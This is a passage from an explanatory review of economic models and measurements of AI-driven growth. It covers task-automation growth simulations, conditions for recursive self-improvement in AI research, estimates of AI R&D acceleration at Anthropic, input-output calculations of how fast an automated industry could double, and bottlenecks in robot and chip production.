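The model includes only weak feedback from research. It sets the research budget as a share of GDP, so in the extreme scenario research gets about a third more resources by 2030. But ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, and research still depends on physical tasks such as experiments. The extra resources raise the stock of ideas by 0.6% by 2030, and would eventually raise it by about 10% if they continued indefinitely.

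New ideas in the model also do not improve AI. Korinek and colleagues explain that the productivity gain they assume for each task already includes any gains from AI improving itself. Anthropic considers that the extreme scenario would probably require self-improving AI, which the model does not simulate. Readers who doubt that AI will improve itself therefore have reason to doubt the inputs, and those who expect self-improvement to be powerful could reasonably think the results too low. Korinek and colleagues call their research effects a likely lower bound, and more than one economist who reviewed a draft thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

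Reviewers also disagreed about the scenarios. Some regarded the extreme one as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to any of the scenarios.

### A limited supply of AI workers

The models so far assume how much work AI takes over by a given date. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), written for the RAND Corporation, instead assumes that AI can do everything and calculates how many AI workers the economy can afford. It compares two versions of an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people. In "Agent World", AI agents can replace people in any job, including physical work, and each agent is at least as productive as the average person. Human and AI labour are added together, so there are no bottleneck tasks.

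The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy has bought and how many agents each unit can run. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The share of GDP invested in computing, for example, ranged from 0.3% to 10%.

Tool World grows by 2.0% a year on average, barely above the 1.8% of an economy without AI. Agent World averages 5.8%, with a median of 4.6%. By 2045, Agent World's economy is on average 3.55 times as large as Tool World's, but a few runs with explosive growth raise that average. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy would be about 1.7 times as large. In most runs the two economies take 10 to 15 years to differ clearly, and in about 2% of runs Agent World ends up slightly behind.

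AI that can replace any worker may not produce very fast growth if hardware is scarce. The model's most important input is how many agents each unit of computing can support. Sytsma varies this number across a thousandfold range and classifies the range as highly speculative, with no direct evidence for it. Growth becomes explosive mainly when agents make up at least 90% of researchers, which gives Agent World an advantage of at least 25 percentage points by 2045.

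The timing is still partly an assumption. Sytsma picks a year between 2026 and 2030 after which falling computing costs can make the number of agents grow faster than the stock of hardware, and describes that choice as pure speculation. Moving the date one year earlier is worth about 60% of 2025 GDP in the median run. The model has no explicit limits on energy and no delays from law, retraining or public opposition, any of which could slow growth further.

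### Calculating the pace from investment

In *GATE* (2025), a model by Ege Erdil and others at Epoch AI, the pace of automation depends on investment in chips, data centres and research into better hardware and algorithms. Together these determine "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. More effective compute for training lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and more for running the trained systems provides more digital workers. Automation raises output, and some of that output is reinvested.

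An imaginary planner chooses investments to maximize people's consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption. Expanding quickly costs extra, which slows the loop. Users can also limit natural resources, make the planner uncertain about what AI will be able to do, and choose whether displaced workers find other tasks or leave the workforce.

According to Cunningham, growth reaches 30% a year by 2035 with the default settings. Across other settings, AI raises growth to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3%, and the economy consistently acquires enough computing power to automate most tasks within two decades. Cunningham also quotes growth of 12% when machines do 40% of tasks. Epoch AI gives a figure of more than 20% at a lower level of automation, so Cunningham's figure presumably comes from less favourable settings.

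The model calculates these dates, but they depend on the user's assumption about how much computing full automation requires. *GATE* also treats manual and cognitive tasks alike, so it cannot represent office work being easy to automate while plumbing is hard. Its planner invests far more than real investors would. The optimal AI investment it calculates for 2025 is about $25 trillion, around four-fifths of what the United States produces in a year. Real companies face uncertainty and cannot capture all the benefits of their research, and the model's optional settings for both reduce investment. Erdil does not personally expect 30% annual growth in the United States over the next ten years and thinks such growth will take longer to arrive.

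### Where each model gets its speed

| Model | Pace of automation | Growth in the fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh | Assumed: every task within 20 or 5 years | 18% a year after full automation |
| Korinek and colleagues | Assumed: AI's reach and use in 2030 | 15% in the year to January 2030 |
| Sytsma | Assumed abilities; number of agents calculated from investment | 5.8% a year on average, 2025–2045 |
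| *GATE* | Calculated from investment and an assumed computing requirement | 30% a year by 2035 |

The growth rates in the table are for different periods and levels of automation, so their order is weak evidence of which model is more optimistic. Sytsma's figure is the lowest partly because it is an average over 20 years, including the early years when there are few agents.

None of the models can be used to determine how soon full automation will come. Korinek and Suh's five-year scenario is not evidence that the transition will take five years, and the two-decade timeline in *GATE* is only as reliable as its estimate of the computing that automation needs. Evidence about timing has to come from the models' inputs, and those of Korinek and colleagues are the easiest to check because they start from estimates of actual AI use. By those estimates, AI could do about 14% of human tasks in mid-2026,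 and people used it for about 10% of those, or 1.4% of all human tasks. To reach the modest scenario by January 2030, the 1.4% share would have to double about every 28 months. It would have to double about every 14 months to reach the substantial scenario, and every nine or ten months to reach the extreme one. The simulated economies barely differ before the end of 2027, so figures on AI use could show which scenario is closest before GDP figures do.

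## Models and measurements of AI speeding up AI research

The growth simulations either take AI's future abilities as given or include only weak feedback from AI to AI research. That feedback is the main reason to expect superintelligence soon after AGI. AI companies improve their systems by using more computing power and finding better algorithms, and AI now helps find those algorithms. Better algorithms make AI more capable, so it finds the next improvements sooner.

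Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, and the later ones take more work. Progress therefore speeds up only if AI gets better at research faster than the remaining problems get harder. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, but that outcome depends on the same condition.

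### When the loop sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this race into a condition. They define algorithmic efficiency, A, by how little computing power it takes to train a system of a given ability, so A doubles when the computing needed falls by half. Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The total elasticity of algorithmic progress to its own level is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when A is 1% higher, with the same human researchers and computers:

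total elasticity = direct effect of A on discovery + (effect of AI capability on discovery × effect of A on AI capability)

The direct effect depends on whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. In industries from farming to semiconductors, this effect is well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more researchers. The product in brackets represents the feedback loop through AI.

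If the total is E, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(E − 1). Each time A quadruples, its growth rate halves if E is 0.5, stays the same if E is 1, and doubles if E is 1.5. In the first case, progress gradually slows toward zero; in the second, A grows exponentially. Acceleration is self-sustaining for as long as E stays above 1. Even fully automated research could slow toward zero if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

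### A threshold of 15%

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product of three numbers:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The first number, the return to research, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The third number is about 6.5 when capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. For the product of the three numbers to exceed 1, the second must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index must make AI research at least about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive Anthropic models, differ by one point.

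The actual productivity gain seems to be about 9% per index point. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that its AI had made them four times as productive, and the index had risen 16 points since February 2025, when the company released its first coding agent. A 9% gain per point compounds to a factor of four over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they expect recent points to have raised productivity more than earlier ones.

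The threshold is uncertain. One published estimate puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year, and using that figure instead of threefold lowers the threshold to about 7%. The loop would then already be strong enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. The calculation shows what to measure, but it is weak evidence about whether AI research is above or below the threshold.

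### Software, hardware and money

The calculation also leaves out other technologies. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) develops a general theory of research fields that speed each other up. Suppose that 1% better software speeds up software research by 0.7% and chip research by 0.4%, and that 1% better chips speed up chip research by 0.7% and software research by 0.4%. Neither field could sustain an acceleration alone, since 0.7 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, discovery in each field speeds up by 1.1%, so the two accelerate together. With many fields, progress accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the table of such effects (a measure of how strongly the fields together amplify their own progress) exceeds 1.

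A similar feedback loop can arise when AI's earnings pay for more chips, as in *GATE*. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their calibration partly because they expect it to be slower, but it already operates inside individual companies. The total feedback over several years could therefore be stronger than they estimate.

Davidson's earlier model, from 2023, linked investment, computing and automation. Davidson used it to estimate that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive work to being able to do all of it. That estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it came before coding agents, and researchers can now check some of the quantities Davidson had to guess.

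*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates how fast progress might become after AI research is fully automated. Some of the paper's authors work at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and AI uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a day. OpenAI could therefore match the daily work of 20 million researchers (range 2 million to 200 million), provided that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems.

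In their calculation, software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start. The calculation assumes that there are no other bottlenecks and that the return to research is about 1.4, an average of estimates for three areas of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues set this return at 1, and at that value full automation would give steady progress with no acceleration. For two of the three areas, the range of uncertainty extends below 1.

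### Remaining tasks, computing and time

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) applies the task model to AI research and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it produces on those tasks per unit of computing. In this model, acceleration sustains itself only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people are weak links that limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

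Tadepalli estimates AI capability from the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given the mix of short and long tasks in research, each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work it couldn't do before.

At that pace, AI becomes able to do about nine-tenths of the remaining research tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti found that even the computer industry automated only 4.2% of its remaining tasks a year, but they measured what firms had automated, while Tadepalli's figure covers what AI could do. Tadepalli's figure also comes from self-contained test tasks and relies on the assumption that a task's length is a good guide to its difficulty, so real research probably becomes automatable more slowly.

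An intelligence explosion requires a return above 1 for both capability and efficiency progress. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both uncertainty ranges include values below 1. An explosion occurred in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different inputs, but Tadepalli cautions that this is not a probability, because the inputs are so poorly known. The more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

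This model covers only the computing that runs AI researchers. They also need computing for experiments, which may become a more serious limit. Chan and colleagues conclude that, if experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest software alone cannot cause an explosion. The limit is much looser if small experiments can reliably predict what works at large scale, but nobody yet knows which is true. Some algorithms help mainly in very large training runs, so past gains from better algorithms may have depended on the accompanying growth in computing.

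Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 for each 1% gain. Giving AI agents more computing power may therefore bring little if they run out of easy ideas before people do.

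Chan and colleagues project that internet text will be too scarce after 2028 to sustain the current rate of AI progress. In mathematics and programming, AI can produce its own training data by attempting problems and checking the answers. This may not work in biology, where feedback comes from slow and expensive experiments.

Each round of improvement takes time, too. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that capability can become infinite by a fixed date, as it does in some equations, only if the time per round shrinks towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential even if the time per round doesn't shrink that far. Large training runs can now take three months or more, which would allow at most four rounds a year if each round needed one, but companies can also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

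### Measurements inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised.

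IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its internal work. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. AI did none of the work entirely on its own, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

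The company used its own AI to rate that AI's work, and it published only totals. The trend is still striking, and extrapolating it gives early dates for automated research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's projection that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that research may be nearly fully automated by the end of that year. This assumes that the last tasks are about as easy to automate as the first quarter of tasks, which the weak-link models give reason to doubt.

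METR tried to measure the gain in speed directly, rather than a share of tasks. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

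Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

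Outsiders cannot check much of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a public document in August, Anthropic said the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version of that document that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

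A doubled pace also doesn't prove that the acceleration is self-sustaining, which would require it to continue without growth in staff or computing. Progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best index scores to April 2024, about when companies began to train models to reason at length. METR's baseline period falls almost entirely after that change, so the new acceleration is in addition to the earlier one.

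### Productivity and progress

Some widely quoted figures for AI's effect on research are much larger than METR's factor of two, because they measure different things. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about their own productivity, while Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's count of the code its engineers had added.

| What increased | Increase | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Code added per day at Anthropic, 2021–2024 to spring 2026 | 8 times | Kwa |
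| Productivity, by Anthropic staff's own estimate | 4 times | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Speed of work, by technical workers' own estimate | 3 times | METR |
| Value of work, by technical workers' own estimate | 1.4 to 2 times | METR |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models | about 2 times | Bot Mutiny |

Writing code is only part of research, so an eightfold increase in code does not imply an eightfold increase in research. Kwa, a researcher at METR, infers that Anthropic's researchers have more than doubled their output if the new code is as good as the old, though some colleagues disagree. METR expects gains in speed to be larger than gains in value.

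Estimates differ on how much AI progress speeds up when researchers become more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, and the company estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress would require a gain about ten times as large, or roughly 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that researchers would need to work only about five times as fast. METR later found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. That fits Redwood's estimate better, since nobody had reported a productivity gain close to 40-fold.

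### The harder parts of research

Other leading companies also rely on AI for research. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying it uses AI in practically every part of the company, and Google as saying it uses AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas. These statements describe how widely staff use AI but don't show whether progress has sped up.

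Further acceleration depends partly on whether AI can take over research judgement as well as coding. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. In April 2026, its model Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

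METR's estimate doesn't show how much of the invention AI does. AI can make a laboratory much faster by writing code and running experiments while people still supply the new methods. The speed-up would then level off once invention became the bottleneck. But that limit may not last, because AI's research abilities are improving quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also found that these abilities were becoming harder to measure. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that one of the company's models could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's existing tests could measure.

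### Narrow skill at research and broad skill at work

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps AI improve algorithms, from broad capability, which helps it produce goods and services. Only narrow capability has to grow for AI research to accelerate. So even if the loop becomes strong enough to sustain itself, AI could become superhuman at improving its own training without becoming much better at running a hospital ward or a building site.

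This could happen because AI learns fastest where it can check its answers easily. For example, a computer can test thousands of versions of a program overnight to see which run faster. Much other work has no such test, or takes months to give a result. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled also applies to well-specified tasks, so it is much weaker evidence about work that is less clearly specified.

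Even a narrow acceleration might be short-lived. If the software that runs calculations on a chip is 50% efficient, AI can at most double the software's speed. Bottlenecks can also end the acceleration. If training depends on two equally costly processes, making one of them free cuts the total cost by only half.

Narrow progress could still lead to broad progress. An AI system searching for ways to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns a new job from a few examples, as people do, and keeps learning while it works. Such an algorithm would also help with robots, which have far less training data than language models. If AI-driven research doesn't produce one, AI companies could make years of progress in months while most other sectors still lacked AI that could do their work.

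## Production data: how fast automated industry could double

Even if AI could do the work of every sector, full automation would have to wait for construction, and the speed of construction depends on how much equipment it takes to make more. Governments collect much of the relevant data in input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other.

The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder. Military planners then adopted the method to study how fast American industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union. The Census Bureau now surveys businesses every five years, and the latest detailed tables cover 2017. Each column lists the inputs to one product, such as the electricity, ore and machining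 that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and machines that each industry owns.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy with fixed production methods can grow if it reinvests all its output. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate.

### An economy of steel and machines

A simple hypothetical example is an economy with no workers that makes only steel and machines, from free ore. One machine can make 10 tons of steel a year. Building a new machine takes 5 tons of steel and nine months of work by an existing machine. Making the steel takes a machine another six months, so each new machine requires 15 months of machine time, or 1.25 machine-years.

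If every machine is in use, each one produces 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 new machines a year. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 70% a year and doubles in about a year.

To grow this fast, the economy must keep 40% of its machines making steel and 60% making machines. Suppose it starts with 100 machines, of which 90 can only make steel and 10 can only make machines. In the first year it builds 13 machines and 10 wear out, so it grows by about 3%, and most of its steel goes unused. It has the same recipes as before, but grows more slowly because it has the wrong mix of industries.

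With hundreds of industries, the same balance becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists each industry's output, A the goods it uses up, D the equipment it must replace and B the equipment it needs, all per unit of output. The von Neumann rate is the value of g at which some mix of industries exactly satisfies this equation, with every industry growing at the same pace.

### Automating 398 American industries

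In the series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder applies this method to 398 American industries. Binder assumes that robots and AI replace every worker and that each industry otherwise keeps its 2017 methods. If machine labour cost nothing, the economy could grow at 61% a year, compounded continuously, and double every 1.1 years.

Binder then adds two industries, one that builds robots and one that runs data centres. A robot body costs $30,000 and works around the clock, so it does the work of about four full-time employees. If its work is worth $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in six weeks. Binder also uses a published estimate that 10¹⁵ calculations per second could match a human brain. On that basis, a server with eight AI chips could replace about 130 people who each work 2,000 hours a year. The server would cost about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling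 and power equipment.

Paying for robots and computing lowers the growth rate only from 0.61 to 0.56, so industry doubles every 1.2 years. If both cost ten times as much, the rate drops to 0.33 and doubling takes 2.1 years. A tenfold increase is fairly small for computing, because plausible estimates of how much computing a brain requires span a ten-thousandfold range. If AI needed 100 times the central estimate, replacing a dollar of annual wages would take about $5 of data-centre equipment instead of five cents. Binder accepts that computing costs far above the central estimate could slow growth greatly, but expects those costs to fall quickly.

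These growth rates are much higher than the 15 to 18% a year that the growth models gave for fully automated economies. One reason is that those economies consumed about half their output. With everything reinvested, Jones and Tonetti's figures would give 1 ÷ 2.5 − 0.05, or 35%. Another reason is that Binder's economy stops adding homes and shops, while industrial construction and machinery grow from about 6% of output to 37%. Robots and data centres together make up only about 2%.

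Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion from theory. Automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, they find, while automating research alone might not.

The result is similar in other rich countries. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 of them with coarser data, and excluded Ireland and the United Kingdom because their figures looked unreliable. Results for the rest ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. Binder could not find reliable data for China, which matters because so much of the world's manufacturing is there.

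### Ore, energy, construction and consumption

The next table shows doubling times in years as Binder adds one cost after another. The columns differ in how intensively plants run. The middle column represents wartime-style operation, day and night with realistic stops for maintenance. The last is a theoretical limit with no stops. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between these last two columns.

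| | Plants run as today | Day and night | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Adding robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Adding costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Adding construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Adding consumption of about half of output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Mining gets more expensive as companies exhaust the best deposits and have to dig up more rock for each ton of metal. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. Since nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, doubling the world's buildings and equipment would require mining about as much copper as has been mined in all of history. Binder estimates that each ton of copper would then take 1.4 times as much mining equipment as today, and 3.3 times as much in an economy ten times the present size. Iron, which industry needs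 in much larger amounts, would take only 1.4 times as much even in the tenfold economy. More expensive metals reduce the growth rate by just 0.02 because metal mining is a small part of the economy.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that producing 30 times today's GDP would take more of the resources now in use than the world has. Binder's estimates do not contradict this, since they only go up to an economy ten times today's size. At that size, the remaining copper ore would be close to the grade below which extraction could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Growth beyond that point would depend on substitutes such as aluminium, which already carries electricity in most overhead power lines.

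Oil would run short much sooner. People have extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels, and about 1.5 trillion remain recoverable. Binder estimates that doubling the stock of buildings and equipment would use 0.7 to 1 trillion of the remaining barrels, and that there isn't enough oil to build an economy five times the present size. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate.

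An economy that switched to electricity would grow more slowly, because clean power needs more equipment. If plants run day and night and construction delays are ignored, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar panels and batteries, at projected 2030 costs. The solar figure includes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agrees is too little for a reliable supply.

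The table's allowance for mining and energy is smaller than this, lowering the rate only to 0.70. If the economy gave up fossil fuels, construction delays would lower the nuclear and solar rates to roughly 0.44 and 0.40, so doubling would take at least 1.6 years instead of 1.2.

Construction delays matter because the steel and machinery in a half-built factory produce nothing. Waiting costs little in an economy that grows by 3% a year but a lot in one that doubles annually. In a simplified economy with a delay of L years between making equipment and using it,

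g = r × e^(−gL)

where r is the growth rate without any delay. If r is 0.8 and the delay is one year, growth falls to 0.49. Doubling r to 1.6 then raises growth only to 0.75, so better machines bring smaller gains when buildings are slow to finish.

Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder's table assumes an average wait of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Since builders add materials gradually, a six-month average wait corresponds to about a year of construction. Longer waits slow growth, but even with two years for structures and six months for equipment, the economy would double every year and a half, not counting mining costs and consumption.

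A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives each industry its own delay and gets a similar result. It also assumes that permits take no time and excludes order backlogs. For example, factories can build a large power transformer in about three months, although buyers wait years for one. Binder reasons that the rest of the wait is a queue, which more transformer factories would shorten. That is true in the long run, but the first companies to expand would still have to wait in it.

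Consumption affects the doubling time more than any of these physical factors. Growth is roughly proportional to the share of output that people reinvest, and Americans now consume about four-fifths of what their economy produces. An automated economy that reinvested only a fifth of its net output would take about five years to double, even with plants running day and night.

Binder also estimates that doubling times could fall to between four and eight months if firms used existing methods to redesign production around machines. New technology might shorten them further.

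### Why the first doubling is slower

All these rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too few robots and machine tools, so it is more like the one with 90 machines making steel and 10 making machines.

A simple formula gives an idea of the delay. Suppose investors put a share i of GDP each year into a new automated sector, which also reinvests everything it makes. If today's GDP, Y, stays constant, the new sector's capital K grows according to

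dK/dt = gK + iY

Starting from nothing, this gives K = (iY/g)(e^(gt) − 1). Total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old economy. That requires capital of kY, where k is the capital-output ratio, so the time needed is

T = (1/g) ln(1 + gk/i)

The United States now invests about 13% of GDP in structures, equipment and housing. With g at 0.56, k at 3 and i at 0.13, the first doubling takes (1/0.56) × ln(13.9), or 4.7 years. The second takes another 1.9 years. If investors put in 0.1% of GDP, the first doubling would take about 13 years. Each halving of investment adds only 1.2 years, because the new sector soon supplies most of its own capital. The growth rate matters more. With g at 0.23, the rate behind the slowest figure in the table, the first doubling takes eight years.

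Two of these inputs are rough, and correcting them would move the estimate in opposite directions. Much of that 13% now goes to replacing worn-out buildings and machines, so diverting all of it would make the old economy shrink. Diverting only half would lengthen the original 4.7 years to 5.9. But a sector that grows at 0.56 a year from its own output must produce at least 0.56 units a year for each unit of capital, so its k can be no higher than about 1.8. Using that value would shorten the original 4.7 years to 3.9.

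Binder also models the transition in more detail, with 71 industries and a planner who decides what to build without letting consumption fall below today's level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because current output is small compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity takes longer to double because the industry is already large and power plants need a lot of capital. Energy output is probably the best single measure of the expansion's progress, since everything else needs energy. It doubles in about four years, and again in another two.

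How soon output doubles depends on how much people save and how long new capacity takes to come into use. If plants ran day and night, new capacity came into use immediately and people saved as much as possible, energy output would first double in 2.4 years. With half-year delays and at most half of GDP going to investment, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second 2.3. With one-year delays and investment of 30% of GDP, the first would take 6.7 years. Converting existing buildings would save a few months at most, because most are in use and houses are poorly suited to manufacturing.

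The model starts on the day machines can do everything, and the machines' owners begin to expand immediately. The years before that date and any hesitation after it would add to the model's timeline. But some of the shift towards robots and heavy industry could happen earlier, as companies automate part of their work, and that would shorten the transition.

### Sixteen thousand humanoids

Robot makers would start from a very small base. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, mostly for research or marketing. Humanoid output had been doubling every six months, but they consider this pace anomalous because the numbers are so small. The robotic arm industry, which is mature and makes 570,000 arms a year, has been doubling its output only every eight years.

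They then suppose that at the end of 2027 robots become able to do most manual work and demand becomes practically unlimited. In that case, making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. For comparison, Goldman Sachs's 2024 forecast was 1.4 million a year by 2035, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026).

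Output would have to more than triple every year from its 2025 level to reach even 5 million by 2030. American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, when the government could redirect whole industries. The United States took four years to build a wartime synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

Factories and a few specialised parts limit how fast robot production can grow. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and usually two years or more in the West. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

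The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million a year of the planetary type. A humanoid needs about six, though one with very dexterous hands could need three times as many. At six each, robot makers could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year if they bought the entire supply. Denain and Rivière think that reducer output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged, because making reducers doesn't require clean rooms or the extreme precision of chip manufacturing.

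Prices are harder to compare because the machines differ. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla aims to sell its full-sized Optimus for $20,000. But Binder estimates that humanoids currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and gets to $30,000 by assuming production on the scale of the car industry. The test with tenfold costs prices a robot at $300,000, which is roughly what it would cost if mass production brought almost no savings. Even then, the economy would double in about two years once it had the right mix of industries.

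The two estimates of robot numbers are broadly compatible. Binder's transition model has more than 20 million robots about four years after full automation. If each robot did the work of four people, building 5 to 10 million a year would add the equivalent of 20 to 40 million workers each year. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories throughout, so their figures could be too low for later years, when robots would help build robots.

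### The dispute over chips

Robots also need computing power, and production of advanced chips is among the hardest to expand. In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an engineer at a Samsung chip factory considers AI that can do all digital office work at ten times human speed. The engineer estimates that it would raise growth in advanced chip capacity from 14% a year to only about 17 or 18% over two to three years, even with capable humanoid robots. Capacity would then double in a little over four years instead of five.

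One reason is that the most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the tiny circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each machine costs about $300 million and takes 12 to 18 months to deliver. ASML could not increase production until its suppliers expanded. Chip factories take two to four years to build.

Another reason is that engineers have to find defects by making real chips. A silicon wafer passes through thousands of steps over several months, and a change at step 50 can cause a fault at step 350. AI can analyse the results faster, but it still has to wait for the next batch. Humanoid robots would add little because machines already do nearly all the work in these factories except maintenance and repair.

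The engineer has direct experience of the industry but calls the 20 to 30% improvement in the growth rate a guess. The estimate also covers only the first few years. Over a decade, robots could build more chip factories and more factories for ASML's suppliers.

Others in the industry also see chips as the main limit. Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, says in the interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that he expects ASML to be the biggest constraint on AI computing by 2030. He does not think power in the United States will be a lasting problem. Google, for example, has already paid deposits on gas turbines for 2028 and 2029. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* reports that advanced manufacturing capacity for processors and memory already falls short of demand from AI.

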